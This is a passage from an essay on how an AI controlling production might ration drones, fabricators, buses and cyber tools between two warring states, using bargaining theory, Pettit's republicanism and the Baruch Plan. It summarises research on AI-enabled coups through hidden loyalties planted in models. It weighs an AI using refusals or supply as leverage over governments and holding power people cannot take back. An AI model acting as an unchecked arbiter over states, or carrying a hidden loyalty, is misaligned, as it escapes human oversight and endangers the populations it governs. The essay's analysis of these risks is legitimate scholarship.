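Both texts discourage a model from taking charge of a war. Anthropic wants refusals to be a way of not taking part, and warns that a model could misuse them as leverage. An AI that declined to make shells for A would respect that limit, but one that offered A shells in exchange for a new constitution would be using them as leverage. Anthropic also wants to avoid giving AIs high-stakes power that people can't take back. Sole control of most of the world's factories would be that kind of power, so an AI that followed Anthropic's constitution should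 be trying to give up the control that A is asking it to use.

These documents can't settle everything, partly because the companies can rewrite them whenever they like. Anthropic's covers its general-access models, and the company says in it that some specialised models don't fully fit. It may therefore not fully apply to the versions of Claude the department used, which were made for government. Published aims also aren't evidence of how models behave. In the tests of models' judgment, one sentence about alignment changed their answers.

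### An army that never refuses

The strongest reason for letting an AI refuse is that one that always obeyed could help a few leaders seize a state. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing a state has always needed many people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The officers refused, and the coup failed within days. If obedient machines did the work of soldiers and officials, leaders might no longer need that cooperation.

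The paper describes three ways this could come about:

- A head of state openly deploys AI systems that obey him personally, first in the civil service and then in the army.
- Somebody builds a hidden loyalty into a model. It passes ordinary tests, spreads through many institutions and later acts for its secret master. Models that help to train their successors might pass the loyalty on.
- A few people, perhaps the leaders of an AI company, have sole access to abilities such as superior planning or cyberattack, and use them before anyone else catches up.

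Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse to help with coups, and military AI to obey the law rather than individual commanders. They also want outsiders to search models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share control of the most powerful systems.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on machines that can replace most soldiers. A's 200 drones can't do that, but the fabricators might mass-produce machines that can, so the argument is much more relevant to them.

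The argument partly supports the department, because an AI that serves any lawful purpose is at least not loyal to one man. But if the commander's own lawyer always decides what is lawful, the limit protects nobody from the commander. The argument also counts against leaving the decision to the developer, whose managers could be the small group in question. A soldier must obey most orders but refuse manifestly criminal ones. This is a reasonable model for an AI in an army, provided its refusals are as narrow as the soldier's and its owner tests them beforehand.

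### Pettit's kindly master

Suppose the AI supplies A fairly for fifty years and interferes only when A is about to commit an atrocity. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say that A's people are still not free.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never gives him an order. The slave acts only with his master's permission, and nothing protects him if the master's mood changes. He has to watch that mood, flatter the man and keep quiet about things that might annoy him. Pettit therefore rejects the common view that freedom means nobody interferes with you, which he thinks leads to the absurd conclusion that this slave is as free as anyone. He defines domination as the ability to interfere at will in choices another party would otherwise be free to make.

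Country A would meet all three conditions if it depended on the AI for air defence. Its ministers would start to ask for the AI's opinion of a bill before they asked for parliament's. Much of this already happens between states, as Ukraine showed with its round of thanks when Starshield service returned in October.

Pettit doesn't object to all interference. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. They interfered with him, but on his terms. In the same way, Pettit argues, a law doesn't dominate citizens who share control over it and can contest how officials apply it. Binding rules could therefore reduce the AI's domination of A if

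1. people in A and B's region had a real say in making them;
2. the AI and its developer couldn't change them alone;
3. someone else could enforce them;
4. A and B could challenge a decision before a judge who doesn't work for the supplier.

A published policy meets none of these conditions. It usefully makes the supplier predictable, but the kindly master could also publish his rules and still have the power to change them. A contract that locks in the law as it stands today, as OpenAI says its own does, does somewhat better on the second condition because neither party can rewrite it alone.

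Some philosophers doubt that rules can fully prevent domination. Thomas Simpson argues that anyone strong enough to restrain the powerful could also dominate the people they protect. If an international force could compel the AI to supply A, A would depend on that force. The best reply is that many separate people would have to act together to abuse such power, while a single owner could do it on a whim. That makes domination less likely and less complete, but doesn't eliminate it.

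Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a reliably benevolent master takes away very little of it. This would be a good defence of the AI if anybody could verify that it would still be benevolent in fifty years. Nobody can now, and in the meantime A's ministers would be adjusting their bills to please it.

Having another supplier, or its own factories, would free A from dependence more surely than any rule. This is uncomfortable for a cautious AI, because the fabricators are the most dangerous item on A's list and also the only one that could end A's dependence. But A's citizens, and above all the people of B's region, would then depend on whoever controlled the machines.

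### Is refusal the safe default?

An AI unsure of its own judgment has some reason to refuse. If it withholds a drone today, it can still send one next month, but it can't take back a shell once it has been fired. Refusing also gives people less opportunity to exploit it through deception. OpenAI's default to inaction reflects similar caution, and Anthropic notes that refusing never breaks the absolute prohibitions it places on its AI.

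Being unsure doesn't by itself favour refusal. Let p be the chance that supplying is the right choice, X the number of deaths if the AI supplies wrongly, and Y the number if it refuses wrongly. Supplying leads to (1 − p)X expected deaths, and refusing leads to pY. Supplying is better when p is greater than X/(X + Y). The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Good | Deaths if supplied wrongly (X) | Deaths if refused wrongly (Y) | Supply if p is above |
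|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Interceptor drones | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Strike drones | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| Fabricators | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |

An AI that is only 30 per cent confident should send the buses and the interceptors and refuse the rest. If deaths the AI helps to cause count double, the thresholds rise to about 4, 29, 86 and 95 per cent, which makes the interceptors a close call but leaves the other answers unchanged. Refusing by default therefore makes sense for fabricators but not for buses.

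Critics of refusal also object that it favours whichever side is already stronger, as the embargo did in Bosnia. More precisely, it favours the side with larger stocks or other suppliers, and which side that is can change during a war. If A has the better air force, refusing both sides may help A in the first month. But if A has run out of missiles by the sixth month and B's backer is still delivering, the same refusal may help B.

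So the AI can't claim that refusing is neutral. It needs reasons to refuse, just as it needs reasons to supply the technology, and it should review a refusal when the balance of forces changes. This doesn't mean it should arm the weaker side, which may have started the war or may be weaker because hardly anyone supports it.

The timing of a refusal also matters. The D.C. Circuit's fear of a model that stops cooperating during an operation applies equally to air defence that shuts down during a raid. An AI that has begun to protect a city should at least keep defending it until the raid ends.

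### How many people should be able to say no?

No single party should make the whole decision, but the parties should not have to agree on everything either. Suppose that the AI, its developer and the government each judge one request in five wrongly, and that their errors are independent. If all three must approve a delivery, only 0.8 per cent of the requests that deserve refusal get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but only 51 per cent of those that deserve approval do. If approval from any one of them is enough, 99.2 per cent of the requests that deserve approval get through, but so do 49 per cent of those that deserve refusal.

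The errors of the AI, its developer and a government won't be fully independent, since a government can pressure a developer and a developer trains the AI. Even so, the calculation is a reason to use different procedures for different goods. Strike drones should need a government's licence and the developer's agreement, and the AI should also be able to refuse. Fabricators should also need the agreement of an international body that hears both A and the people of B's region, because the effects could last for decades and reach A's neighbours. If no such body exists, fabricators should be withheld for now.

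The buses need the opposite arrangement. States and developers should agree in advance that the AI may evacuate civilians from either side who ask to leave, without waiting for approval, and that a court or an international body will review the evacuation afterwards. Interceptors need an arrangement between these two. The government should license them in general terms before a war, so that the AI can send or fly them within hours of A's request. Either the government or the developer should be able to stop further deliveries.

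## How could an AI ration technology without feeding the war?

Suppose the licences are in place and the AI may send A interceptor drones within hours. It still has to decide how many to send, for how long and on what terms, and what to give B. A delivery that is harmless in itself can make the war worse, because A and B will change their plans as soon as they expect it.

### Six rules for dividing supplies

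The simplest rule is to give both sides the same amount, which spares the AI from judging their causes. But if the sides start out unequal, the same amount will affect them differently. Suppose A has 1,000 working drones and B, which started the war, has 100. If the AI sends each side 200, A's advantage falls from ten to one to four to one. The aggressor gains more, and the two sides have 400 more drones to fight with. To equalise the effects, the AI would have to send unequal amounts, and it would then be choosing the balance of forces itself.

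The AI could instead match outside help, sending A only enough to offset what B's backer delivers, as Mill and Walzer allowed. This would restore the balance between A and B from before the backer joined in. A backer that expected the AI to offset every delivery would have little reason to send any. The rule fails when the two suppliers count deliveries differently. If each overestimates the other's last delivery by 20% and matches its estimate, deliveries that begin at 100 drones will pass 200 by the fifth delivery, although both suppliers only mean to keep up.

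Defensive equipment protects A's cities and does B no direct harm, but it can free A's other forces to attack. If interceptors let 2,000 soldiers defend A's cities as well as the 8,000 who now man the guns there, the AI has in effect given A an attacking force of 6,000. A well-shielded government may also attack more readily, because B can no longer hit back.

Supplying by need gives the most to whichever side has more people in danger, which could be B if A is bombing the region. This is the right rule for buses, medicines and water pumps. But leaders can exaggerate the need, as they did in the Rwandan camps, and A can spend the money it saves on pumps on shells. At worst, a commander may learn that leaving civilians in danger brings in supplies.

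If supply depends on conduct, each side gets more technology while it spares civilians and less when it doesn't. But if the AI stops supplying A's air defence because A's officers shelled a village, people in A's cities may die. The AI should therefore attach its conditions to things the government wants but civilians can do without, such as spare parts for A's bombers. The rule also gives each side a reason to provoke or fake an atrocity by the other, and a patient government can behave well until it has stockpiled what it needs.

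Under the last rule, the AI supplies both sides with generators, pumps and perhaps fabricators during a ceasefire, for as long as neither attacks. This suits the losing side, which wants a pause anyway, better than the winning side. A single faction could also end the supply for everyone by firing a rocket, so the AI should cut off only those it can show broke the truce. A harder problem is that supplies arriving during a ceasefire change who would win if the war resumed, and the side falling behind can foresee this.

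### Why sides fight when a deal would be better for both

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war is costly. Two sides could agree beforehand to the division they expect a war to produce, and keep what the fighting would destroy.

Suppose A and B both want the revenue from a border crossing, which is worth 1. A would win a war for it with probability 0.4, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 0.2. A can expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from war, and B can expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Any division that gives A between 0.2 and 0.6 of the revenue is at least as good for both sides as fighting.

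Fearon finds two main reasons why even sensible leaders might fail to reach such a deal. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan couldn't convince Russia that its forces were good just by saying so, because Russia had no reason to believe it. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have made winning harder.

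The other is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them will have a reason to break it later, and nobody can force that side to keep it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks this often explains long wars better than bluffing does, since after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength quite well. He shows that several kinds of commitment problem have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

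The side that is losing strength may attack even if it never expects to be attacked. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Germany's leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but would have had little reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

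### How promised weapons can provoke an attack

Suppose that A and B agree to a ceasefire and divide the crossing's revenue, worth 1 in each of three periods. Either can go back to war at any time. The winner would take the revenue of all the remaining periods, and the war would cost each side 0.2. A would win with probability 0.4 now, but the AI has promised it weapons that will raise this to 0.8 from period two. B reasons as follows:

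1. If B attacks now, it can expect 3 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.6.
2. If B waits, the most that A can give it in period one is the whole revenue, which is 1.
3. From period two, B could expect only 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 from a war, so A won't need to offer it more than that.
4. Waiting therefore brings B at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. This is less than 1.6, so B attacks before the weapons arrive.

A would offer more to prevent this. If B attacks, A can expect only 3 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.0, so both would be better off with a deal that gave B 1.7 and A 1.3. But even if A handed over all of the first period's revenue, it would still owe B 0.7 later, when it could get away with paying 0.2, so B has no reason to believe that A would pay the full 0.7.

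The promise of weapons has therefore hurt A too. Without it, the two sides could have kept sharing the revenue, and A could have received up to 1.4.

The AI can remove B's motive to attack by promising A less. If A's chance of winning from period two is p, waiting gives B up to 1 + 2(1 − p) − 0.2. This is at least the 1.6 that B gets by attacking, as long as p is no more than 0.6. At exactly 0.6, B does equally well either way, so a prudent supplier would stay somewhat below that.

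The AI could also deliver the technology in steps. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 0.6 in period two and reaches 0.8 only in period three. A can then give B the whole revenue in period one, 0.6 in period two and nothing in period three. B receives 1.6 in total and would never do better by attacking.

The ration doesn't make A any richer over the three periods. B can always get 1.6 by attacking immediately, so a lasting peace has to give it at least that much, which leaves A with 1.4 whether or not the AI supplies anything. A's benefit has to come from outside the example, such as the lives interceptors would save if the ceasefire failed for some other reason.

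### What the limit of 0.6 depends on

The limit moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Highest chance for A, from period two, that doesn't make B attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| B believes that A's present chance is 0.3, not 0.4 | 0.45 |
| A will give up at most 0.8 of the revenue in period one | 0.50 |
| There are ten periods instead of three | 0.44 |
| Once armed, A splits with B what both save by not fighting | 0.70 |
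| Once armed, A lets B keep all of that saving | 0.80 |

The result for ten periods is the most discouraging, because B then has many years of revenue to lose and one generous period can't make up for them. A could still reach 0.8 by period six if the AI delivered in five steps, but B might have to receive all the revenue until then.

The last two rows concern who sets the terms once A has its weapons. The example follows Fearon in assuming that A sets them and leaves B no more than B could get by fighting. Powell works out the most that a rising side could credibly leave the other. From period two, A could expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 from a war, so it would never settle for less. B could therefore get at most 0.6 of the remaining revenue, for a total of 1.6, which is exactly what it gets by attacking. So if A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, A can avoid war only by letting B keep everything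 the two sides save by not fighting. An equal split of that saving would bring B's total to only 1.4, so B would attack. If A's chance rose above 0.8, B would attack whatever A could credibly offer.

A good argument for tying supply to conduct is that it can make promises more credible. If A promises B a fair share of the revenue, and the AI will stop supplying A with spare parts if A breaks the promise, B has more reason to believe the promise, although B must then trust the AI as well.

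The example also assumes that a war would settle the dispute permanently. If B's victory might last only a year, B would gain less by attacking, and A could safely receive more. And it assumes that the revenue wouldn't make either side much stronger. If the sides were dividing a mountain pass instead, A's concession in period one could help B win. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because, as Fearon explains, it didn't trust Stalin to stop there.

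The weapons must also arrive late enough for B to act first. If the AI delivered them overnight and in secret, B could expect only 3 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 from attacking, and A could easily offer it that. But B would then have 0.4 out of a total of 3, and the people of its region would be at A's mercy. After one secret delivery, B might also attack on a rumour of another.

No AI could work out how many drones would take A from 0.4 to 0.6. An AI would do better to watch whether B's commanders are moving fuel and recalling troops before a delivery date, and to postpone or shrink the delivery if they are. The arithmetic can help the AI avoid provoking B, but it ignores justice. It treats the revenue as a prize and has A pay off B, which started the war, regardless of what B deserves.

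### Shields on one side or both

Fearon's theory also helps with the problem of defensive equipment. In the single-period example, any division giving A between 0.2 and 0.6 of the revenue is better for both sides than war. But if striking first is an advantage, A might win with probability 0.6 if it attacks and only 0.2 if B does. A would then need at least 0.4 of the revenue to hold back, and B would need at least 0.6. Only one division satisfies both, and any larger advantage would leave none.

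An advantage for the defender has the opposite effect. Suppose A wins with probability 0.3 if it attacks and 0.5 if B attacks. Any division that gives A between 0.1 and 0.7 will now keep the peace.

Interceptors have this effect only if they help A defend without helping it attack. If they free enough soldiers to give A a 0.6 chance of winning no matter who attacks first, the range moves to between 0.4 and 0.8, which is no wider than before but worse for B. Protecting towns on both sides, where the law allows it, is therefore safer than protecting only A's.

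Cheap air defence might remove another cause of war. Powell points out that a state may attack because guarding against a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to destroy it. If A gets its interceptors for almost nothing, this reason for attacking B is weaker.

Fabricators are the worst case because machines that copy themselves would shift power by a large amount in a short time, which Powell identifies as the danger. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the same reasoning to states and argues that if one state approached superintelligence, its rivals could attack first. B might react the same way to ten fabricators crossing A's border.

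### Keeping each good within its limits

A small ration can become a large one if A saves it up or converts it. The AI therefore needs end-use control, and the best kind depends on the type of good.

The AI could supply interceptor drones with software that lets them fly only over A's towns and the approaches to them, and that shuts each drone down after four weeks unless the AI renews it. If the AI sent 20 a week and renewed none, A would never have more than 80 working drones, so it couldn't save up 200 for an offensive.

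Neither limit is secure. Armies jam and fake satellite positioning signals, so the software needs a rule for when a drone can't determine its location. If the rule is to stay on the ground, B can ground the drone by jamming it, but if the rule is to fly, A can escape the limit by jamming its own drones. The AI should probably let interceptors fly and accept some misuse, but keep strike drones grounded.

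Remote disabling works in cases nobody foresaw, such as a captured depot. It also creates the most dependence, because A would have air defence only for as long as the AI chose. SpaceX's speed cap put Ukraine in a similar position. With an expiry date, A knows at delivery how long a drone will work and can plan for that, though it still can't be sure of the next delivery.

A remote switch also carries a military risk. If B's hackers could trigger it, B could shut down A's air defence an hour before attacking. This would give B the kind of first-strike advantage that makes peaceful bargains harder to find. The AI should therefore use only expiry dates in the interceptors that guard cities, and both expiry dates and a switch in any strike drones.

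A fabricator needs limits on what it can make. It would run only files that the AI had approved, and A would have to ask for anything new. This is stricter than a list of forbidden designs, which A could easily evade by splitting a shell into harmless-looking tubes and caps. The AI could also compare the metal going in with the goods and scrap coming out. If a machine used ten tonnes of steel in a week but produced only eight tonnes of pump parts and one of scrap, inspectors would look for the missing tonne.

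The most valuable limit is on copying. If every fabricator needs a controller chip that fabricators can't make, A can have only as many fabricators as the AI has sent chips. The AI should supply fabricators only if outside engineers have tried and failed to get around this limit, because once A can copy them, recalling one won't correct the mistake.

A permitted list would involve the AI deeply in A's civilian life. Perhaps for decades, a town that wanted a new kind of water valve would need the AI's approval. An international body could approve civilian designs instead, and ordinary tools could stay on the list permanently. Even so, sending A finished pumps would often be better, because A could keep and repair them without asking anyone.

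Transport needs inspection more than software. The AI keeps the buses, and relief workers check for weapons and armed men where passengers board. The evacuation of 300,000 people in ten days would take 600 departures a day. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 100 hours a day, so the AI would need at least five checkpoints working round the clock. With only one, the evacuation would take more than a month. If inspectors are scarce, the AI should check a random sample of buses instead of holding up the rest.

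The buses create less dependence than anything else on A's list, because people need them only until they have left. But a family that has reached a camp still needs food and shelter, and a way home after the war.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority in a speech published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and do enough research to recognise cheating.

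This would have made inspection simpler. If only the authority may run dangerous plants, inspectors don't need to work out why someone else is running one, because running it is already a violation. The same would be true of fabricators if only an international body could operate unrestricted ones.

The plan grew out of an earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the report's experts wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would have all of them if the authority collapsed. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a plant could make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. An army that seized an unlocked fabricator might make shells within days, so the same arrangement would give B far less warning.

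Both versions also relied partly on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to work in power stations but not in bombs. Baruch warned that the public overestimated this safeguard. Zaidi and Dafoe add that denaturing wasn't technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. An AI that trusts its lock on a fabricator could be making the same mistake.

The two powers disagreed about who should make the first concession. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the whole system worked. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet counter-proposal put disarmament first. Countries would destroy all their bombs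 within three months, and the great powers would keep their vetoes over enforcement.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the American plan as a way to preserve a monopoly. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

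Better drafting would probably not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for him, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that, under any such scheme, inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed so much that the Soviet Union would have felt in danger.

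A and B would face a milder form of this problem. A's army won't want inspectors near its depots if they might tell B where the depots are. An AI could inspect the depots itself and tell B only whether A had kept to the limit. This would work only if B trusted the AI, which B might well refuse to do while the AI was defending A's cities.

The order of steps is easier to improve. The AI should ask each side for a little information at a time and give something in return at every step, so that neither side has to reveal everything before receiving anything. It should also offer substitutes for the technology it withholds. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A is more likely to accept being refused fabricators if it receives pumps, generators and interceptors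 the same week.

The AI might also be in a stronger position than the United States was. The Soviet Union could reject the plan because it could build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1949. If the AI controls nearly all advanced production, neither A nor B could easily do the same.

### Tiered access to cyber capabilities

Baruch's authority would have run the dangerous plants and licensed safer uses to everyone else. In 2026 AI developers began doing something similar with their models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software, but companies wrote the rules.

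Anthropic's scheme for Claude Mythos Preview had essentially two tiers, its chosen partners and everyone else. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, has more. Its ordinary safeguards restrict risky requests, but people who verify their identity can do more security work, and selected security teams can apply for more permissive models.

These schemes give defenders a head start, so they ration time as much as capability. If attackers will have a comparable model in six months, that head start is long enough for a hospital that can install a repair in three months but too short for one that needs a year, however carefully the developer chose its partners.

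Tiered access is easier to enforce than most limits on weapons. The model normally stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can see suspicious use and close an account. Fabricators inside A's territory would be much harder to supervise.

But a company tends to admit organisations it already knows, and a government can change the tiers. The US government's limits on Mythos, for example, turned a scheme based on who could be trusted to repair software into one based on nationality. In the worked case, A's ministries would probably qualify as defenders of hospitals and power stations. Its army might then use their access to break into B's networks, while the hospitals in B's region, which no company had vetted, would have no access.

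The AI could avoid much of this by keeping the tool and sharing the results. It could search the software of hospitals and waterworks on both sides for flaws and send them only the repairs. A skilled attacker can often work out a flaw by comparing the software before and after a repair, so both sides should get each repair on the same day.
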